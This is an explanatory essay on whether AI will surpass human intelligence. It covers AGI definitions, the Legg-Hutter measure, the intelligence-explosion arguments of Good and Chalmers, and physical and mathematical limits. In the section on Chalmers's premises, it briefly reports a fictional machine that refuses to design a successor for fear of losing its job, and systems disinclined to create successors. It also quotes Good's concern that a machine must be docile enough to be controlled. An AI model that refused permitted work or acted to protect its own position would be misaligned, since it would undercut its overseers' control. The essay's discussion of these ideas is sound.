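# Will AI exceed human intelligence, and does intelligence need a society?

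## What it would mean to exceed human intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do intellectual tasks such as playing chess, translating, diagnosing illnesses and proving theorems. Machines have beaten people at individual tasks like these for decades. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether machines will beat people at intellectual work in general. Their disagreement is tied to an older one about where intelligence comes from. Some researchers regard intelligence as a property of an individual brain or machine, which more computing power and better methods can increase. Others think it arises among many minds, through language, teaching and argument, and doubt that a machine could have it, or extend it very far, on its own.

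Most of the argument now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and has it predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the internet. After each error, the developer adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that a program verifies as correct.

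An AI agent is usually such a model connected to tools, like a web browser, and run in a loop in which it picks an action, receives the result and picks again. According to the glossary in CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot in that it completes several steps of a task without new input at each one.

### Four questions in one

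"Will AI exceed human intelligence?" combines questions that have different answers and need different evidence. Whether it is possible depends on whether anything in physics, mathematics or the nature of minds would prevent every machine that anyone could build from doing it. How likely it is depends on what people will build, pay for and permit. Someone can think it is possible and still expect present methods to stall well short of it.

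*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's laboratory DeepMind, describes how fast these changes would come as depending on two opposing rates. AI can speed up research, including research on AI, but each further advance tends to take more effort and money than the last. No one can reliably measure the gap between those rates early on, and a small gap compounds into a large difference, so the report leaves open whether the changes would take months or decades.

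A superhuman intelligence might be one system or many. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the familiar picture of a single vast mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong" and expect a large society of people and AI agents instead. Genewein and colleagues allow for either form. They point out that a developer can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory, so a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Whether that counts as one system or millions depends on how much the copies share.

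### What "general" can mean

A chess computer can beat every living player but do nothing else. It lacks generality, which researchers have understood in several ways. Psychologists observed long ago that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the statistical factor that summarises this tendency *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the AI debate has drawn little on this research. That neglect is partly excusable, because *g* describes how abilities vary together among people, and a machine may be far better than people in one ability and far worse in another. Some critics see this unevenness as a reason not to rank minds at all.

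In AI, "intelligence" more often means breadth. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and separated two things that most of them mix: breadth, which is how many tasks a system can do at a given level, and depth, which is how high that level is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day already were AGI because they could attempt almost anything in many languages. Morris and colleagues answer that a model which attempts mathematics without reliably getting it right has breadth but too little depth. They do not require physical skill, though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among his five tests for AGI.

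Others care less about what a system can do now than about what it can learn. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes this view furthest. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, that no system with finite resources could excel at everything, and that we should measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. A system with stored solutions to ten thousand kinds of problem has great breadth but may be unable to solve a new kind, so it could meet one standard and fail the other. It seems best to require both, and to define general intelligence as the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

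### The Legg-Hutter score

The most ambitious attempt to make this exact does without human beings altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, which is any rule that determines the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes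 μ, a measure of its complexity. Each environment has a weight of 2 to the power of minus *K*, so each additional bit halves the weight. Υ (upsilon), the agent's score, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards over all environments in *E*.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point to the intelligence-test item 2, 4, 6, 8. People answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Some environments must get more weight than others, since no one can spread equal weight over infinitely many, so the objection is to the grounds for favoring simple ones.

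A toy case with two environments shows the weights at work. In one, adapted from Legg and Hutter, the agent has two buttons and earns reward whenever it presses the one that it did not press last. The other is chess. Suppose that the shortest program for the button game is 3 bits long and the shortest for chess 10 bits (the true figure for chess would be far larger). The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1024. A chess computer that wins every game and gets nothing from the buttons scores

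1/8 × 0 + 1/1024 × 1 ≈ 0.001.

A simple learning program that spots the pattern after a few presses, collects 0.9 of the available reward and loses every game of chess scores

1/8 × 0.9 + 1/1024 × 0 ≈ 0.113,

more than a hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played only chess: superb in one complex environment, useless in nearly all the simple ones, and therefore very low on the scale.

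The toy case also shows a weakness in the measure, because program length depends on the language the program is written in, or formally on the choice of "reference machine". In a language with chess built in as a command, chess might need 3 bits and the button game 10. The chess computer would then score 0.125 and the learner about 0.0009, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change in this way and that no elegant solution exists, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the reference machine is simple.

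Nobody can compute the score, partly because there are infinitely many environments, but more fundamentally because *K* cannot be computed either. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its job requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those never stop, and there is no general method for telling which. So one can find a short description of an environment and never be sure that no shorter one exists. Legg and Hutter suggested getting around this by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by the length of the programs used. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

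Although no one can calculate the score, it gives a definite meaning to the idea of a scale that continues past human intelligence. The highest possible Υ belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that is itself impossible to compute. The mathematics doesn't mark a human level below that maximum, and it doesn't establish where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well a person would do, because much of the brain is specialised for handling what human senses deliver, and they allow that some learning algorithms might not be far behind. The score is also an average over every computable world, so it may have little to do with success in this one. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score only as background and define their working terms by comparison with people.

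### Compared with whom?

That comparison requires a particular group of people, and writers have chosen very different groups. DeepMind has proposed two frameworks. A third, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), gives AI the test batteries that psychologists use on people and converts the results into a score from 0 to 100%.

| Term | Whom the AI must match or beat | On what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | a median person | most cognitive tasks | Genewein and colleagues |
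| "Competent AGI" | the median adult who has the skill in question | most cognitive tasks | Morris and colleagues |
| AGI | a well-educated adult | the whole range of human cognitive abilities | *A Definition of AGI* |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | every individual human | a wide range of tasks | Morris and colleagues |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | large, well-coordinated groups of experts | virtually all tasks and domains | Genewein and colleagues |

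Genewein and colleagues treat the entries in the top two rows as the same thing, but they differ slightly. Most people cannot program, so a system that writes a short working script already beats the median person at programming, but the median programmer is harder to beat. From here on, AGI means a system that meets the lower bar of being about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people across virtually all domains, with the comparison group named each time.

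The best expert in each field is a standard between the median person and the organised group. No one is a leading oncologist, tax lawyer and number theorist all at once. A machine that only matched the best expert in every field would therefore exceed every individual who has ever lived, without exceeding any of them in their own speciality. Genewein and colleagues say that such a system would arguably count as a form of superintelligence, though it would fall short of their own threshold.

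The report's own bar is very high. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. Even ten thousand people would put in 100,000 years of expert labour, about the effort of a whole research field or a large corporation. The system should also be faster, by a factor of ten or more. The date fixes what the human side can use, because people become more capable as their tools improve. If they could use any tool, they could in principle build a superintelligence, hand it the problem and never lose. The report also considers, but does not adopt, a stricter test on which an AI counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to the result.

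Much public disagreement arises because people don't say which group of humans they are comparing AI with. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. By contrast, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses the well-educated adult as its standard. It finds that the systems in a 2025 study fail, because the standard requires parity across the full profile of abilities and those systems had serious gaps, notably in long-term memory. Newer models have since overtaken those systems, but the finding shows how much the verdict depends on the standard. The word "superintelligence" is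 also used more loosely now. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes Mark Zuckerberg describing it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", while Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objects to executives using the word for AI in general.

Evans and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that it is unclear what "human scale" could mean, given that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". This objection has some merit even at the bottom of the table. The median person who sits a test relies on a language, a number system and years of schooling that other people created, and the language model has learned from text that millions of people wrote. We can still compare one collective with another, as the 2010 bar does, provided that we specify which collective we mean and what equipment it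 has.

### Three claims about society

When people say that intelligence is social they may mean any of three things.

The developmental claim is that a mind becomes intelligent only by growing up among other minds. For example, a child learns a first language from people who talk or sign to them, and would not work one out alone.

The constitutive claim is that being intelligent partly consists in taking part in social practices, such as giving reasons and following shared norms. On this view, when a pupil writes that 12 times 12 is 144, her answer is a judgement and not just a mark on paper, because others can ask for her reasons and correct her by a standard she shares with them.

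The collective claim is that most of what we call human intelligence belongs to groups and their accumulated knowledge, not to single brains. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy as a whole. The system he belonged to was, in their words, "functionally more intelligent than he was". They sometimes move from such examples to the much broader claim that intelligence is inherently social. The examples do not establish this, because a scribe may depend on an institution for what he achieves and still be able to think without it.

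A person can accept any one of the claims and reject the others. If an educated woman were stranded for life on an empty island, someone who holds only the developmental claim would say that she is as intelligent as ever, since her upbringing is behind her. Someone who holds only the collective claim could agree that her mind is intact, but would add that she has lost most of what made her capable, because she cannot smelt iron or make penicillin alone and never could. If a machine had no childhood but could argue, accept correction and keep to shared rules, someone who holds the developmental claim would have to deny that it is intelligent or explain what took the place of growing up. Someone who holds only the constitutive claim would not count the missing childhood against it.

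## The case that AI will surpass us

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that AI will surpass us. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

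The argument starts from a machine already far more intelligent than any person. Good's case for reaching that point relied on a guess about cost. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would not be worth the money. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

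Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), suggests why he expected this last stretch to be short. He observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much, but that going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost.

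Good's dates were badly wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. But he expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and correction, which is broadly how developers build AI systems today. The missed dates do not test his prediction of an intelligence explosion, because nobody has built the machine that would set it off.

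### Chalmers's three premises

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and the word covers several assumptions. The philosopher David Chalmers separated them, so that a sceptic would have to say which one fails. The argument of Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, runs:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
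3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, superintelligence will follow soon after.

He defines human-level AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, an idea close to AGI. He defines superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. This compares the machine with one person, not a large group. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

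Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, such as a decision to stop or a disaster like a nuclear war that destroys the world's chip factories. If better AI were beyond anyone's ability, a premise would be false even without a defeater.

Chalmers bases the first premise mainly on brain emulation. As far as biologists can tell, the brain is a machine, in that its parts obey physical laws. If so, engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can imitate. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build devices that use those processes too. The philosopher John Searle has argued that a simulated brain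 might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence as behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. This definition leaves open whether machines can think, but it is enough for asking whether they will outperform us.

Chalmers also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, people who can plan ahead should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it fails on almost every other. In a later reply, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that this raised enough doubt to make the evolutionary argument secondary. Other critics worried that AI would lack a body or a culture.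 He replied that builders can supply both, by giving a system a robot body and other intelligent systems for company, or by simulating a brain's surroundings along with the brain. He allowed an extra century for this. If he is right, the need for a body and a culture would make human-level AI harder to build but not impossible.

Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

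### Can the method that reaches human level go further?

The second premise depends on an extendible method, Chalmers's term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he says it isn't extendible because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since beyond a certain point, simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. So although emulation best supports his first premise, it gives little direct support to the second. He replies that engineers could run emulated brains faster or in large groups, alter them, and learn from them how to build something better. He also expects that if machine learning can reach human level, people will soon improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

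Language models make this a practical question, since a perfect predictor of human writing might write only as well as people do. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar idea, their co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", that a system trained on human concepts may recombine them endlessly without forming new ones. They think a present-day model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has run the experiment at that scale, and few people would have got there from the same starting point either. Human scientists took more than two centuries after Newton and made many new observations along the way.

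Training by trial and error may avoid the barrier, because the system learns from results instead of copying human examples. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The program started with no knowledge of the board game Go and played better than any human after three days, without seeing a human game. Go programs as a whole took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. If other abilities are like Go, the gap between average and outstanding human performance is small for a machine, and a method that reaches the average would need to improve only a little to cross it.

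But the rules of Go determine who won. General intelligence has no comparable scoring method, and people may be unable to judge work that is better than their own. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and list it among the possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence. Current methods therefore seem most likely to extend to fields where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent batch of several hundred AI-written manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can verify. They also describe a fairly broad consensus that current methods will not reach AGI without additions such as the ability to keep learning after training. Any method that does reach AGI will differ somewhat from today's, and the case that it can be extended rests on the record of machine learning in general.

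### Does each generation improve on the last by as much?

Chalmers regards the assumption behind his third premise as the most crucial in the whole argument. He calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations the latest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Now suppose that the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The process can then run for ever and never get more than about 21% above its starting point. (Both cases assume a scale on which such percentages mean something.)

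The computer scientist Drew McDermott objects that no method can be extended without limit and that intelligence would level off as the gains shrank. Chalmers answers that a method needs to extend only far enough to get past human level, because more intelligent systems would then think of new methods. He also doubts that the gains would shrink, because small differences in ability seem to him to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of the sort. But Turing also had mathematical training and colleagues that the average person does not, so the example tells us little about what a 10% increase in ability alone would do.

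A teacher at a talk in Berkeley offered a parody that exposes the same weak point. It defines a superteacher as someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. No such explosion has happened. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that pupils' brains may limit what any teacher can achieve. AI designers can change the learner itself, but that difference doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. Economists have since built growth models around that question.

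The argument also works if intelligence is not a single quantity. Chalmers says it needs only one ability that amplifies itself and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Programming would amplify itself if better programmers could create better programmers. Without the link, the explosion would yield superb programmers and perhaps not much else. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure of intelligence that people devise will be biased towards human concerns. Chalmers was content with this, since a machine that scored extremely high on such a measure would still be extremely good at something we value.

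Chalmers thinks a lack of will is more likely to stop the process than a catastrophe or an energy shortage. People may decide not to build such systems, or the systems may be disinclined to create their successors. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and he replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might prevent advanced AI, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then build it first. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that competition between countries could override a deliberate slowdown. The argument therefore leaves open whether people and machines will choose to build the systems they become able to build.

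### Why human ability is not a natural ceiling

Chalmers's premises would fail if humans were about as intelligent as anything can be. That would be a strange coincidence, because the limits on human brains have little to do with thinking. Good suggested that the human head may be about as large as it can get without making us top-heavy, and our neurons as small as they can get without too much noise in their signals. MIRI adds that the birth canal cannot get much wider without making it harder to walk upright. Engineers, by contrast, can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

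Brains are also limited to the power a body can supply, about 20 watts. They use it far more efficiently than present computers do, but a data centre can draw many millions of times as much. Signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second along the fastest nerve fibres and at a large fraction of the speed of light in a wire. According to MIRI, transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This doesn't make a computer think ten million times faster than a person, because billions of neurons work at once. Good made the same point about the million-fold advantage he expected, and concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably also need to do a vast number of things in parallel.

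Finally, death limits how much a person can learn. Good estimated that no one can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and each new person has to start from nothing.

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and that culture keeps adding to what people can do, so humans might reach Chalmers's superintelligence without AI. Chalmers replied that three centuries at this rate would add 90 IQ points, a large gain but far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a person.

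### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

Even if intelligence beyond the human level is possible, AI may not reach it. To argue that it would, Genewein and colleagues rely on a list of six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow as computers get faster or more plentiful.

Three of these advantages would make a single system more capable. It can take in and produce information very quickly. Today's language models can read several books in seconds. It can think faster, either by running on faster hardware or by exploring many lines of thought at once. It can also have a far larger memory, both for what it has learned and for what it is working on. A lawyer with a thousand-page contract has to keep turning back to earlier clauses, whereas a system with enough working memory could have every clause in view.

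The other advantages have no close human equivalent. An AI system's owner can move it to a better computer, and it need not end when a machine breaks down. The owner can also copy it exactly, pause it and restart it. Training more human researchers takes years, but the report estimates that a developer could run about twenty times as many artificial ones within hours by taking computers off other work. Copies can also share experience directly. A surgeon can summarise what she learned from a difficult operation, but her colleagues still have to practise. When one copy of an AI system learns something, the developer can apply the resulting adjustments to all the others that have the same design. Sharing works less well when a system only watches recordings of another's actions, because they may not show what caused those actions.

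The computer scientist Neil Lawrence sees a possible drawback in machines' high bandwidth. People can exchange far less information with the world than their brains process. He argues that this limit forces them to form deep models and abstractions, which a machine without it might never develop. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions, but are unsure whether this solves the problem.

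### Ten thousand copies

Suppose that a company has an AI system as capable as a good human researcher and ten times as fast, and runs 10,000 copies of it. If the work divides perfectly, the copies together do 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 times as much as one researcher. That holds for 10,000 separate projects. A single project usually contains steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and these matter far more than one might expect. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain:

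$$S = \frac{s}{f + \frac{1-f}{N}}$$

Here *S* is how many times faster the group finishes than one person, *s* is the speed of each copy compared with that person, *N* is the number of copies, and *f* is the share of the work that has to be done in sequence. With *s* = 10, *N* = 10,000 and *f* = 5%, the gain is

10 / (0.05 + 0.95/10,000) ≈ 200.

Suppose a project would take one person 20 years, and one year of that work has to be done in sequence. At ten times human speed, the sequential year takes 36.5 days. The other 19 years of work, spread over 10,000 copies running at that speed, take less than two hours. Because the sequential part takes up nearly all the time, adding a million more copies would make almost no difference, while doubling the speed of each copy would double the overall speedup to about 400 times.

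The law also applies to people. A team of 10,000 human researchers would finish the same project about 20 times faster than one researcher. The machines would still finish ten times faster than the team, entirely because each machine works faster than a person. On a project like this, copying mainly saves the company the trouble of finding, training and coordinating 10,000 people.

### Limits on any intelligence

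Some research steps take the same time however quickly the researcher thinks. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years. If the sequential 5% of the project consists of waiting for experiments, the machines' tenfold speed no longer helps with it, and their gain falls from 200 to 20, the same as the human team's. Genewein and colleagues include this among the limits on any intelligence. Simulation can replace some experiments, but no one can yet simulate living organisms or whole economies precisely enough. Building things also takes time, energy and materials.

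Chalmers argues that even if AI never became much cleverer than we are, speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. A fast enough machine might do their calculations in a second, but the project also had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which no amount of thinking could have finished in that time.

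Physics also sets limits. No signal can travel faster than light, erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, and a region of finite size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. Ignorance is another limit, because measurements are never perfectly precise, and in a system like the weather, small errors grow until long-range prediction fails.

Other limits come from mathematics. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing power barely helps. If a system has to try every combination of a set of on/off switches, each additional switch doubles the work, so 100,000 times the computing power lets it handle only 16 more switches. Shortcuts often give good answers anyway, because these limits usually describe the worst case. For a few problems, such as telling whether any given program will stop, no general method exists.

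Genewein and colleagues accept all of this and still think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability. Logic and the speed of light constrain people as much as machines, and nothing suggests that our brains are close to what physics permits. They think progress would more probably stop where additional computing power becomes unobtainable or no longer brings much benefit, and that this point would match the human level only by coincidence.

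They are most confident about groups of AI systems. Even if the abstraction barrier kept every individual system at the level of AGI, they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast copies would amount to superintelligence. This step needs more support than they give it. AGI only has to match a median person, and adding more average chess players to a group does not make it play like a grandmaster. Identical copies also share the same blind spots, and the report leaves open whether near-identical models can gain from collaboration as varied groups of people do. According to the report, the first AGI should already be superhuman at many tasks, which would help. But to beat organised experts in every field, the copies would probably need to roughly match a specialist wherever the work required one, and AGI does not guarantee that.

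## The view that intelligence is not a single scale

Good and Chalmers write about machines more intelligent than any person, as if all minds could be ranked on a single scale with plenty of room above us. Some critics say there is no such scale, so "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. Others say there is one, but people are already near the top. The French AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, has argued for each view in turn.

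### The no-free-lunch theorem

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet claimed that general intelligence does not exist. He thought this followed from the "no free lunch" theorem, whose best-known versions David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. The simplest version is about predicting yes-or-no facts. If every possible way the facts could turn out is equally likely, then every method of predicting the unseen ones is right, on average, exactly half the time.

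Suppose two forecasters know whether it rained on Monday and Tuesday and have to predict Wednesday. Each day is either wet or dry, so there are eight possible patterns for the three days. One forecaster always predicts that Wednesday will be like Tuesday, and the other always predicts the opposite.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
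| wet | wet | wet | right | wrong |
| wet | wet | dry | wrong | right |
| wet | dry | wet | wrong | right |
| wet | dry | dry | right | wrong |
| dry | wet | wet | right | wrong |
| dry | wet | dry | wrong | right |
| dry | dry | wet | wrong | right |
| dry | dry | dry | right | wrong |

Each forecaster is right in four cases out of eight, and no other rule would do better. Any weather on Monday and Tuesday fits exactly two patterns, one with a wet Wednesday and one with a dry Wednesday, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. Chollet concluded that a method can be good only at particular problems. In his view, an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus and a person's for being a person, so neither is general.

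Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued in its *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. In real weather, for example, wet days tend to follow wet days. Suppose the all-wet and all-dry patterns each have probability 1/4 and the other six each have probability 1/12. The first forecaster is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the second with probability 1/3. Treating all patterns as equally likely is a strong assumption. Someone who believed it could see a coin land heads a thousand times and still give even odds on the next toss.

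Yudkowsky used coins to show how one method can be more general than another. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for one bent coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It starts at one half and moves towards the true frequency of heads for any coin, so after a couple of hundred tosses it does about as well on the bent coin as the fixed rule. But if a coin repeats heads, tails, tails over and over, Laplace's rule settles at one third, while a person soon predicts every toss. In a world that contains patterns, Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed rule, and a person is more general than either.

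He thinks people are more general than octopuses in the same way. Evolution never prepared people to walk on the Moon, but they did it because they could work out what the Moon has in common with Earth. If the theorem allows that difference, it also allows a machine to be more general than a person.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests a better argument for Chollet's side. It calls the no-free-lunch theorem uninteresting, because an intelligence needs to do well only in most environments, but asks whether even that might be very hard. This could be true, and it would be a reason to expect slow progress. However, showing this would require evidence about actual systems, which the theorem doesn't provide.

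### Intelligence as a ratio with a best value

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a more recent post in which Chollet takes a different position and describes intelligence as a conversion ratio between the experience a system is given and the ability to handle new situations that it gains. This ratio has an upper limit because no one can learn more from data than the data contain. Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to the optimum.

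If nobody could work out the rules of a card game from watching fewer than four hands, a player who needs five would have almost no room to improve. Machines might still be faster or have better memories, but Chollet treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence and says that people can mostly get them from tools.

As Towell points out, this view fits badly with the no-free-lunch theorem. If every method is equally good across all possible problems, a learner can be close to optimal only for a particular class of problems. Chollet could choose a class, such as the problems that arise in a world with simple patterns, but he would then be accepting Yudkowsky's answer to his earlier argument. Towell thinks people are close to optimal only at the kinds of problems our ancestors faced.

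Comparing people with present AI can't show that people are near the optimum. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and whatever evolution built into the brain. Even if it were fair, it would show only that people learn from much less than language models do, and language models may be very far from the optimum.

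Test scores don't settle the question either. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC, in which the solver sees a few examples of a rule and applies it to a new case. Towell gives people's score as about 85%, and counts their lead over AI as real evidence for Chollet's view. People have since lost that lead on the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5%. But the model had far more training than any person gets, so its higher score doesn't mean it learns more efficiently.

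A better test would use problems for which mathematicians can calculate the best possible performance. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes a test of this kind by Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues, who compared language models with a theoretical ideal predictor. Psychologists have already done the same with people for some simple judgements. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a film would last, given how long it had been running. The typical answers were close to the statistical ideal.

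People do much worse on other problems. In 1978 Ward Casscells and his colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%, because in a group of 1,000, about 50 healthy people and one sick person will test positive. Nearly half of the respondents said 95%. People seem to be close to the optimum in some areas and far from it in others, which is a weaker claim than Chollet's argument needs.

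A learner that is as efficient as possible can still be less capable than another. If two learners are equally efficient but one has a thousand times as much experience, that one will know far more.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, which ranks all minds on a single scale. On this model, AI has to pass through human level on its way from narrow systems to superintelligence.

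In their nonlinear model, they define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others. Reducing this to a single number would require dividing thinking into types of task, deciding how much each type counts, and combining the results. They argue that any such formula would be arbitrary, because another equally reasonable formula would give a very different answer. For example, picking out a cup on a cluttered table takes very complex processing, but nobody can say how much it should count compared with solving word puzzles.

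The two models lead to different conclusions about an AI's odd errors. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways that people don't notice but that make an image-recognition program mislabel it. The program might label a strawberry as a toy poodle, for example. On the linear model, no system near our level would make this mistake, so the program must be far below us. On the nonlinear model, the program has a blind spot, as people do. For example, people see two equal lines as different lengths when the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward.

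Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that such errors can be reasonable in their own way. The researchers altered pictures so that a program would mistake, say, a dog for a cat. They then labelled the pictures with the program's wrong answers and trained a new program on them. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new program recognised ordinary photographs far more often than chance. The alterations must have contained features that help to tell the animals apart but that people can't see.

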